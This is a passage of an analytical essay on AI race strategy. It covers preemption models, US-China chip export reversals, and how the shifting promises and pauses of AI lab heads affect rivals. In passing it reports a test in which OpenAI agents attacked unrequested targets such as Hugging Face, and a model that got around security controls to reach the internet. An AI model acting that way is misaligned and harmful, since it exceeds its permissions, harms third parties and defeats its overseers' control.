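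Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful because MAIM is a form of preemption and was never meant to work by retaliation. But under the definition of strategic stability used here, they are conceding much of Mazarr's point, because a rival has a strong incentive to strike first whenever it believes that a bid is close, and that belief may rest on a false alarm.

### When the fear of disaster does not deter

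The nuclear comparison has another weakness. In the Cold War, a worse disaster gave leaders more reason to hold back, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this is not true of an AI race. His model, first released in December 2025, uses these quantities:

- **V** is the value of the prize to a state that acts first and succeeds.
- **I** is what acting costs that state.
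- **p** is the chance of success. In the nuclear case, success means destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. In the AI case, it means that the AI does what its makers intended.
- **D** is the cost of the disaster that follows if the attempt fails.
- **S** is the share of a successful AI's value that goes to the side that comes second.

In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits keeps the peace it already has, which Tan counts as 0. A state that strikes first expects pV − (1 − p)D − I. It therefore strikes only if

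V > [I + (1 − p)D]/p

The larger D is, the larger the prize has to be.

In the AI race, a state that deploys first expects (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I. If it waits, its rival deploys instead, and it expects SpV − (1 − p)D. The disaster term is the same in both cases because an uncontrolled AI would harm everyone. It therefore cancels out, and the state deploys if

V > I/[(1 − 2S)p]

Suppose that I is 1, p is 50 percent and the winner takes everything, so that S is 0. In the nuclear case, a state deploys only if the prize exceeds 12 when D is 10, or 102 when D is 100. In the AI case, the prize must exceed 2, whatever D is. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The name is slightly misleading, because the loss is relative to a world in which nobody deploys. In the model, a state can't get that world by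 waiting, because its rival will deploy anyway.

Everything depends on that last assumption. Let w be the chance that the rival will deploy if the first state waits, with the same risk of disaster. If it doesn't, nobody deploys and both sides get 0. With S at 0, the first state now deploys only if

V > [I + (1 − w)(1 − p)D]/p

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (w) | Prize needed if D is 10 | Prize needed if D is 100 |
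|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 102 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 |
| 90% | 3 | 12 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 |

Tan's result is exact only in the last row. If there is even a 10 percent chance that waiting would prevent the disaster, a state that fears a loss of 100 needs a prize six times as large as before.

Waiting could also make the disaster less likely if the rival is certain to deploy eventually. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, following p = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research improves safety. But he compares the two sides' payoffs at the same moment, so a state that waits gains no extra safety. If the rival's later deployment had a 55 percent chance of success instead of 50, the prize needed with D at 100 would again rise from 2 to 12.

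A reputation for being committed to racing is therefore especially harmful, because it pushes w toward 100 percent and removes the restraint that fear of disaster would otherwise provide. Sabotage could have the opposite effect, since a state that can stop its rival's project has less reason to rush its own. Tan's assumptions rule out this advantage of MAIM.

A reputation for carelessness may be worse still. Tan considers a state that thinks it would handle AI more safely than its rival. If it puts its chance of success at 50 percent and the rival's at 40, and D is 100, the smallest prize that would justify deploying falls below zero. The state would deploy an AI that was worth nothing to it just to stop the rival from deploying first, and a larger D would strengthen its incentive to do so. Tan sees this reasoning among the heads of AI labs, several of whom have justified their haste by pointing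 to their competitors' supposed failings.

Other models give more reason for hope. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. Tan explains a similar disagreement between his model and an earlier one by saying that the earlier model describes states deciding whether to start a race, while his describes states already in one. These situations may be less different than they sound, because a state can still stop during a race if it believes that its rival might stop too.

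One of Tan's own remedies is to share the prize. If the second side received a quarter of the value, the prize needed would double from 2 to 4. He also warns that good monitoring could backfire near the end. A leader that sees its rival is far behind has time to be careful, but a laggard that sees the leader is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Under MAIM, it might attack instead.

### Surviving sabotage instead of threatening it

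In Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would first formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most important, it would disperse, conceal and protect its AI facilities, and prepare its infrastructure and population to cope with AI-enabled attacks and accidents, whoever caused them.

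Mazarr thinks this is enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Since new discoveries need testing and new weapons need building, he expects no single moment to give one country total dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja instead expect a recursion to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months measures how fast models improve, not how quickly a government can turn them into power, so it does not settle the disagreement. Mazarr admits that fear of a sudden defeat could still tempt leaders to attack, but he sees little sign of it so far in Washington or Beijing.

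He also concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. A promise from a volatile leader would be even less credible. Resilience avoids this weakness because, as Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues, defensive measures are mostly unconditional, so a rival can take account of them without guessing what anyone will do next.

They can also make false alarms less dangerous. In the earlier example, a leader who expected to lose 20 by carrying out sabotage acted whenever the probability of a real bid was above 20 percent. If sabotage works only 90 percent of the time, his threshold rises to 22 percent, and he still acts on an alarm that is right 30 percent of the time. If resilience cuts the success rate to 50 percent, the threshold rises to 40 percent and he ignores the alarm. But he also ignores it when the bid is real, so this solution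 will appeal more to people who share Mazarr's doubts about sudden dominance.

Protection is expensive, and Mueller adds that it may have little value if it leaves some weak points exposed. Some attacks on AI also require so little investment that a government might try them even with a small chance of success. Even so, RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) goes further in favor of protection, recommending a more resilient AI industry and defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

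The two camps disagree most sharply about what heavy protection would mean to a rival. Mazarr sees it as a way to remove the temptation to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that protected its projects while refusing inspections and ignoring mild sabotage would be confirming its hostile intentions. Delaney therefore advises people who prefer MAIM to leave American labs somewhat exposed, and people who prefer an American lead to protect them early.

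The timing of protection against sabotage may matter as much as the amount. A rival who expects to lose the ability to sabotage a project within a year has a reason to act before then. Protection that a government builds slowly, before anyone thinks superintelligence is close, is less alarming than a sudden effort by a leader whose intentions are already in doubt.

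## What sudden changes in AI chip controls do to a rival's plans

Washington can slow Chinese AI labs by stopping American companies from selling them chips. This is milder than sabotaging a rival's training run, which no government has yet done, as far as outsiders know. Washington has reversed its chip policy so often since 2025 that the history of these controls is now the best record of how a rival plans around sudden policy changes.

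### Washington's reversals

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. In the meantime, it was unclear which parts still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

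Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within American export limits, but the US government halted sales to China in April 2025, then reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the reversal as part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. That December, Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power by the measure American regulators use. The chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

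In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Commerce Department's export control office, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, after Beijing approved them case by case. Most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

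In November 2026, policy changed several times in two weeks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the leading advocate of selling to China, resigned after reports of his relationship with the head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of helping China obtain Nvidia chips. On November 16 Washington announced a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centers abroad, and the next day Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling H200s in China. The rule took effect on November 19, the same day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and told him that while the two of them were in charge "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). On November 23 Nvidia reinstated Huang after Trump had lobbied for his return.

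The rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 units each. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which Washington considers likely smuggling routes, now also requires a license unless the customer is American-owned. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

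A Chinese company that accepted the August 2026 terms and kept most of its H200s abroad could therefore be worse off three months later for having kept them there. Its existing license may protect it, but it could not have relied on that when making its plans.

### Beijing's reversals

China has used its own controls in much the same way. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to Biden's chip curbs, and in October 2025 it announced the rare-earth controls. It suspended both in November 2025, after Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. Beijing's suspensions usually have an expiry date, which makes them easier to plan around than an American announcement. The minerals suspension was due to end on November 27, 2026, and the pause on the rare-earth controls ends on January 10, 2027.

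Beijing has also restricted its own companies' chip purchases. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to China again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Officials then discouraged large companies from buying it.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Until the list is final, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the proposal,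 but foreign companies that build products on Chinese models now can't be sure they will get the next one.

### Why a buyer hedges

In an invented example, a Chinese lab is choosing between American and domestic chips for the next two years. A plan based on American chips is worth 100 if supply lasts and 40 if a ban interrupts it. A plan based on domestic chips is worth 70 either way. The lab should choose American chips only if it thinks supply is more than 50 percent likely to last.

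The lab can also buy a reserve of American chips. Suppose that holding a reserve for a year costs 30, because the chips age, and that facing a ban without one costs 150. The reserve is then worth holding if the chance of a ban within the year is above 20 percent.

| Chance of a ban each quarter | Ban within a year | Supply lasts two years | Buys a reserve | Plans around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 66% | No | American chips |
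| 7% | 25% | 56% | Yes | American chips |
| 10% | 34% | 43% | Yes | Domestic chips |
| Ban already permanent | – | 0% | Cannot | Domestic chips |

A small increase in the perceived risk changes both decisions. If the lab puts the risk at 10 percent a quarter, it buys as many American chips as it can while sales are open and moves its future work to domestic ones. This is a poor result for Washington, which fails to deprive the lab of chips and also loses it as a customer. A permanent ban also sends the lab to domestic suppliers but leaves it no time to stock up on American chips.

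Hedging also lowers the value of the next concession. If readmitting a chip is worth 10 to China each quarter, and there is a 5 percent chance each quarter that Washington will withdraw it, the concession is worth 200 in total. At 25 percent it is worth only 40, so Beijing should offer correspondingly less in return. Domestic factories built during a ban reduce the value further, because they will still be there when the ban ends.

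### What Chinese buyers did

Purchases of the H20 fit this pattern. Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025, when many people expected a ban. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but only about $50 million in the quarter that ended that October, after Washington had let sales resume. Either buyers' fear of another reversal or the Chinese regulator's campaign against the chip would explain this drop, and the sales figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

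The H200 has the same problem. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) describes more licensed buyers but negligible deliveries, with officials in both capitals watching closely. Some of the delay may have come from the American side. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, in The Information, cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

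There is better evidence that labs looked for chips elsewhere. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power will come from rented data centers abroad and another 7 percent from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). If Washington closed both routes, China's other sources would have to grow by about two-thirds to make up the loss. Catalini and Rugaber write in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT* that Megaspeed alone has reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips.

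Moonshot tried to get Nvidia chips through several countries. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused it of using banned Blackwell chips in Thailand, probably to train its models (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In early November it was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). After Washington announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

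*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. In an extra six months, the length of tasks that leading models can handle would roughly triple at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. Moonshot could reduce the effect with smaller updates or more efficient training. People close to the company might also exaggerate to win help from Beijing or to persuade Washington's critics that the rule is harsh. Still, the company scrapped a $150 million deal within days, which suggests it took the rule seriously.

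Figures for domestic production are older and less certain. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. Two companies with full H200 allowances could have obtained as many chips, and better ones. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, and James writes that Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market by that August. Huawei's growth is what the mechanism predicts, but demand for AI chips was rising everywhere, so some of it would have happened anyway.

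The United States also hedged. In July 2025, three months after China first restricted rare-earth exports during the tariff war, the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. That contract remains in force despite any later Chinese promise to keep exports flowing.

### Leverage, factions or retaliation

If the American reversals were deliberate leverage, Beijing should work out what Washington wants and bargain for it. The H20 case fits this reading fairly well, since Washington withdrew the chip and then, by Lutnick's account, returned it as part of a trade deal. The November 2026 rule does not fit, because coercion needs a demand and Trump did not attach one. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) reports that hours after the rule came out, he told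 reporters he understood "both sides" and would make a decision. He might have been playing the reasonable president whose officials were hard to restrain, much as Kissinger presented Nixon to Dobrynin. But then he would probably have offered Xi relief in return for concessions, and no such offer has become public. Seitz and Talmadge's account of the tariff retreats would also lead Beijing to discount any threat he did make.

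The official record more strongly supports a quarrel between factions. Unusually for an agency publishing a rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler oversees, distanced itself from its own, describing it in a press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). Three days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained on television that four departments and offices had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months but "Commerce has the pen", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, describe Bessent confronting Lutnick in the Situation Room, which a Commerce spokesperson denied. According to Waldvogel and colleagues, Trump had earlier told Lutnick to pursue restrictions on Nvidia's chips, and Lutnick had resisted because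 he feared a trade war.

On this reading, Trump's temperament explains the sudden changes less than his failure to settle a dispute between his officials does. A foreign government could still forecast policy by watching which officials control the drafting, but its forecasts would be poor in weeks when that control shifts. Beijing seems to share this reading. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. China may be divided as well. Waldvogel and colleagues quote Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks the more influential people in Beijing want to wean the country off Nvidia altogether.

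Retaliation best explains the moves of 2025. On September 29, 2025, the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Beijing announced the rare-earth controls ten days later, Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff the day after that, and in November both sides suspended their measures. Each move was sudden, but neither government had to be erratic to make it. Retaliation explains the November 2026 rule less well. China's draft on 23 technologies came a month earlier, so the timing allows for retaliation, but American officials had been studying the overseas loophole since at least July, and their campaign gained its momentum from the Megaspeed scandal.

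Beijing has not retaliated so far. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry extended the minerals suspension, though it could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension lapse.

Under the earlier inequality between threat and assurance, Beijing gains from restraint only if it makes further American curbs clearly less likely. A rule issued during a truce that China was observing suggests that curbs will come anyway. Trump's campaign for Huang probably eased that worry. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that the Chinese found it "very reassuring". But according to ChinaTechNews' *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026), the new Congress,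 which Democrats will control from January, seems ready to tighten the curbs further. Trump's friendship with Xi cannot reassure Beijing about what Congress will do.

Events over the next few months should help distinguish the three readings. Licenses granted soon after Chinese purchases or concessions would suggest leverage. If approvals rise or fall when someone else takes over the drafting, factions are the better explanation. New US curbs within days of Chinese ones would suggest retaliation. Early drafts of the November rule would be even more useful, because they would show whether officials wrote it before the scandal and whether anyone planned to trade it away.

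### Would a steady ban have had the same effect?

China would probably have built up its chip industry even if American policy had been steady and strict. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, long before Washington restricted AI chips. Morrison Foerster argues that American controls have expanded since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". A Chinese planner who ignored the reversals and followed only that trend would still have concluded that dependence on Nvidia was unsafe.

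The Netherlands has never let its company ASML sell China the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. That policy has been about as steady as export controls get, yet Chinese engineers reportedly had their own prototype by early 2025, although it had not yet made working chips. A firm ban clearly does not prevent a determined effort to develop the technology. Allowing sales may not prevent one either, since Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 just when Washington was allowing them.

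Volatility probably affected Chinese companies more than the Chinese government. ByteDance and Tencent wanted Nvidia's chips, which were better and worked with the software their engineers already used. A steady policy of selling them chips one generation behind might have kept those customers and denied Huawei their orders. Huang makes this argument when he calls giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". This argument holds only if Beijing would have allowed the purchases, and its conduct since July 2025 makes that doubtful. Chinese state-backed media renewed their calls for self-reliance even as investors celebrated Huang's return, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

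The companies' order books would be better evidence than anything public. If orders for Huawei chips jumped after April 2025 and stayed high when the H20 came back in July, the reversal did lasting damage to Nvidia's position. If orders had been climbing at the same rate since 2022, the general direction of American policy was enough to explain the increase. If they rose only after Chinese officials warned companies off the H20, the companies changed their plans because of Beijing rather than Washington's volatility.

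## When the heads of AI labs are hard to predict

Chip controls limit what a lab can build, but the head of the lab decides how to use the chips it already has and can change that decision within days. In August 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, halted some training so that safety work could catch up (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). A lab head can also postpone a release, stop publishing research, rewrite the company's safety rules, or refuse a government contract.

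Lab heads still answer to other people. A board can usually dismiss them. Investors can withhold money, and OpenAI needs a lot of it. The Chinese business reporter Liu Xiaojie (2026) writes in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that the company's operating loss grew to $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Researchers can leave for a competitor, customers can switch to another model, and the state can block sales or cancel contracts.

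### Extreme beliefs without force

The part of the madman theory about threats of force does not apply to lab heads, because they have no armies. Altman cannot stop a competitor's training run by seeming ready to bomb its data centers. He can threaten lawsuits, lower prices or better offers to its researchers, but these are ordinary business threats, which are credible even if he seems rational.

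The heads of AI labs can also hold extreme beliefs about the stakes. Most executives would not give up billions in revenue to avoid a disaster that a competitor might cause anyway, or accept a small chance of human extinction to launch a product first. Someone who thinks AI will decide humanity's future might do either. McManus would call these extreme preferences, and rivals who know them can predict what that person will do.

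The same belief about AI can lead to opposite actions. A lab head who thinks superintelligence is very dangerous may stop building it, or may hurry so that someone more careless does not get there first. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts both lines of reasoning. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but also that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A competitor who knows this still has to guess how much danger would make Amodei stop.

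Lab heads have little to threaten each other with, so their promises matter more than their threats. The record since 2023 gives competitors several reasons to doubt those promises.

### Who controlled OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the company, and their legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and heard the news shortly before the public did. By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. They included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within the week, and three of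 the four directors who had removed him left the board. Parekh (2026) calls the episode "The Blip" in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

The employees' threat to leave worked much as Schelling said compellence should. Microsoft's offer made leaving easy, so the board could believe the threat without anyone having to look irrational. The board could also keep the staff by giving way.

Outsiders learned that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive does not guarantee control of the company. Suppose a competitor had thought the board and Altman's side, meaning Altman and his supporters, were equally likely to hold real power. Suppose it also expected a dismissal to last nine times in ten if the board held power, but only two times in ten if Altman's side did. After seeing the dismissal reversed, the competitor should lower the probability it assigns to the board having been in control from 50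 to 11 percent.

The reasons Altman's supporters backed him are less clear. Many employees were loyal to him, but they were also about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company had broken up. If they backed him mainly out of loyalty, Altman could slow down at great expense and keep his staff, but if they did it for the money, they might turn on him. A competitor would need to know which motive was stronger before relying on his promise to slow down.

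The board was also badly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board removed a chief executive over an obvious danger. In that case, employees who shared the board's alarm might take its side.

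### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It wrote that a typical trigger for the promise might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

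If competitors believed this promise, it would make the race safer. A lab slightly ahead of OpenAI would have less reason to skimp on testing if it expected help instead of a last-minute challenge. But OpenAI would judge whether the other project shared its values, was close to success and was ahead. If a competitor thought OpenAI had a 70 percent chance of conceding each point, and the judgments were independent, the chance of it conceding all three would be only 34 percent. The charter also leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", which the two companies would have to negotiate when winning would be worth the most.

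Stepping aside has also become far more expensive since 2018. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* puts OpenAI's value after its restructuring at more than $500 billion and notes that a stock market listing would increase the pressure to make money for shareholders. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, won concessions in that restructuring and predicted that the company would prioritize safety, but it could do that in its own products without ever helping a competitor to win.

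OpenAI has also revised its other statements of purpose. It changed its mission statement six times in nine years and eventually dropped the word "safely", according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. In April 2026 it issued new principles that leave out the charter's promise to step aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, although the charter was still on its website that June. In *Our principles*, OpenAI reserves the right to update its positions and promises to be open about "when, how, and why" it does so. This is probably more honest than the charter, but it gives competitors less to rely on.

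OpenAI probably came closest to joining a competitor in 2023, when the directors who had fired Sam Altman reportedly asked Dario Amodei to merge Anthropic with OpenAI and lead the combined company. He declined, and the directors lost control of OpenAI within days.

### Musk's two messages in 2023

In March 2023 Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later fallen out with it, signed an open letter calling on all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered an AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks earlier, and he announced it in July.

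Many people concluded that Musk had wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up. But he could also have been sincere and raced only because the other labs did not pause, like a player in a stag hunt who races only because the others do. He registered his company before he could know how the other labs would respond, which is evidence against his sincerity. It is not decisive, because registering a company costs little and he could have been preparing for them to refuse.

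Musk's signature could not show which motive he had because it would have served either one, like the friendly message in Baliga and Sjöström's model. He sent another such message in September 2026, when he and several other lab heads endorsed a slower pace. His competitors could learn more from what he gives up, for example if he postpones a training run when he is close to the lead.

### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

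In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a safety policy that committed it to pausing training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would not help if others kept going. It replaced the commitment with a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

Seven months later, in a September essay, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He was worried because AI was speeding up its own development, and because during a test a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that pausing had "made little sense" in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI might go wrong. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly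 reduce the danger.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed publicly by the same evening, Parekh reports. Two days earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed slowing down. Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He also accepted that the shift toward safety would have a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Altman has presented three industry proposals to his employees, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* warns that getting every frontier developer to accept the same approach will be difficult.

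On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. He also promised that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to projects such as alignment (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

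In the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland describes, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. Lifland and his colleagues think this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. The 14-day wait should have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, because it would apply to every new frontier model.

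| Measure | Modeled delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after each frontier model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait after each frontier model | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |

The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their work is not an independent check. They explain that during each wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, would therefore delay superintelligence by about four months, well short of the year or two he hoped for in September. Häggström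 (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, first compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near a cliff. After reading the details in November, he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

Competitors will therefore see a considerable sacrifice if they judge Anthropic by its released models, but almost none if they judge it by its research. Both judgments could be right, because a six-week delay can be expensive in lost sales even if it barely changes when AI becomes dangerous. The expense is some evidence that Amodei means what he says, and it may matter more than the days gained if the delay was meant to persuade others to slow down.

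OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They added that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future, and they wanted every frontier lab to make the same commitment (Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports no new delay by OpenAI, though the company had put off training its most powerful models earlier in the fall, after one of its models got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

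Outsiders have trouble checking any of these pauses, because a pause for safety looks much the same from outside the company as a training run that has gone badly. When OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, some Chinese internet users suspected a marketing ploy, Liu reported, and others wondered whether labs would start citing safety to explain bad runs.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

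A lab and its government can also surprise each other. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The company's terms ruled out using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use the AI for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree.

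Hegseth's department made two contradictory threats. It might label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to cooperate. The first threat treated Anthropic's AI as a danger to the armed forces, and the second treated it as essential to them. Amodei pointed out the contradiction and refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which the government had previously reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked much of the government's action.

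Each side had probably misjudged the other. Officials may have expected a company with a large contract at stake to give in, as most contractors would. Anthropic could expect to lose the contract, but had less reason to expect a penalty that might drive away other customers. In McManus's typology, Amodei looked like a leader with situational extreme preferences. He would not compromise on two uses of AI but was willing to work with the military on nearly everything else. His refusal was easy to believe only for officials who had recognized this pattern, and they have little evidence of it when a lab head has never turned down a government before.

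OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline and said it contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons. If the government rejected those limits from one company and accepted similar ones from another, the dispute may have been partly about who would have the final say.

Cooperating with the government did not protect OpenAI for long. In June, according to Parekh, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Those measures may have had nothing to do with the Pentagon's dispute. But a lab head who saw the government restrict both a company that had defied it and one that had accommodated it could reasonably conclude that accommodation gave little protection. By the fall the government had moved closer to Anthropic's position. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended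 embedded evaluators much like those his company had accepted.

Chinese officials have to interpret all this too. They would have been wrong to treat Anthropic as an arm of the American state in February, or to assume that the two would still be enemies by the fall.

### Does it matter who leads a lab?

A skeptic could argue that the personalities of lab heads hardly matter, because competition and investors push every lab to act the same way. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Competition also affects who gets to lead. A founder who refuses to build frontier AI will not run a frontier lab, and one who stops for long will lose researchers and customers to competitors.

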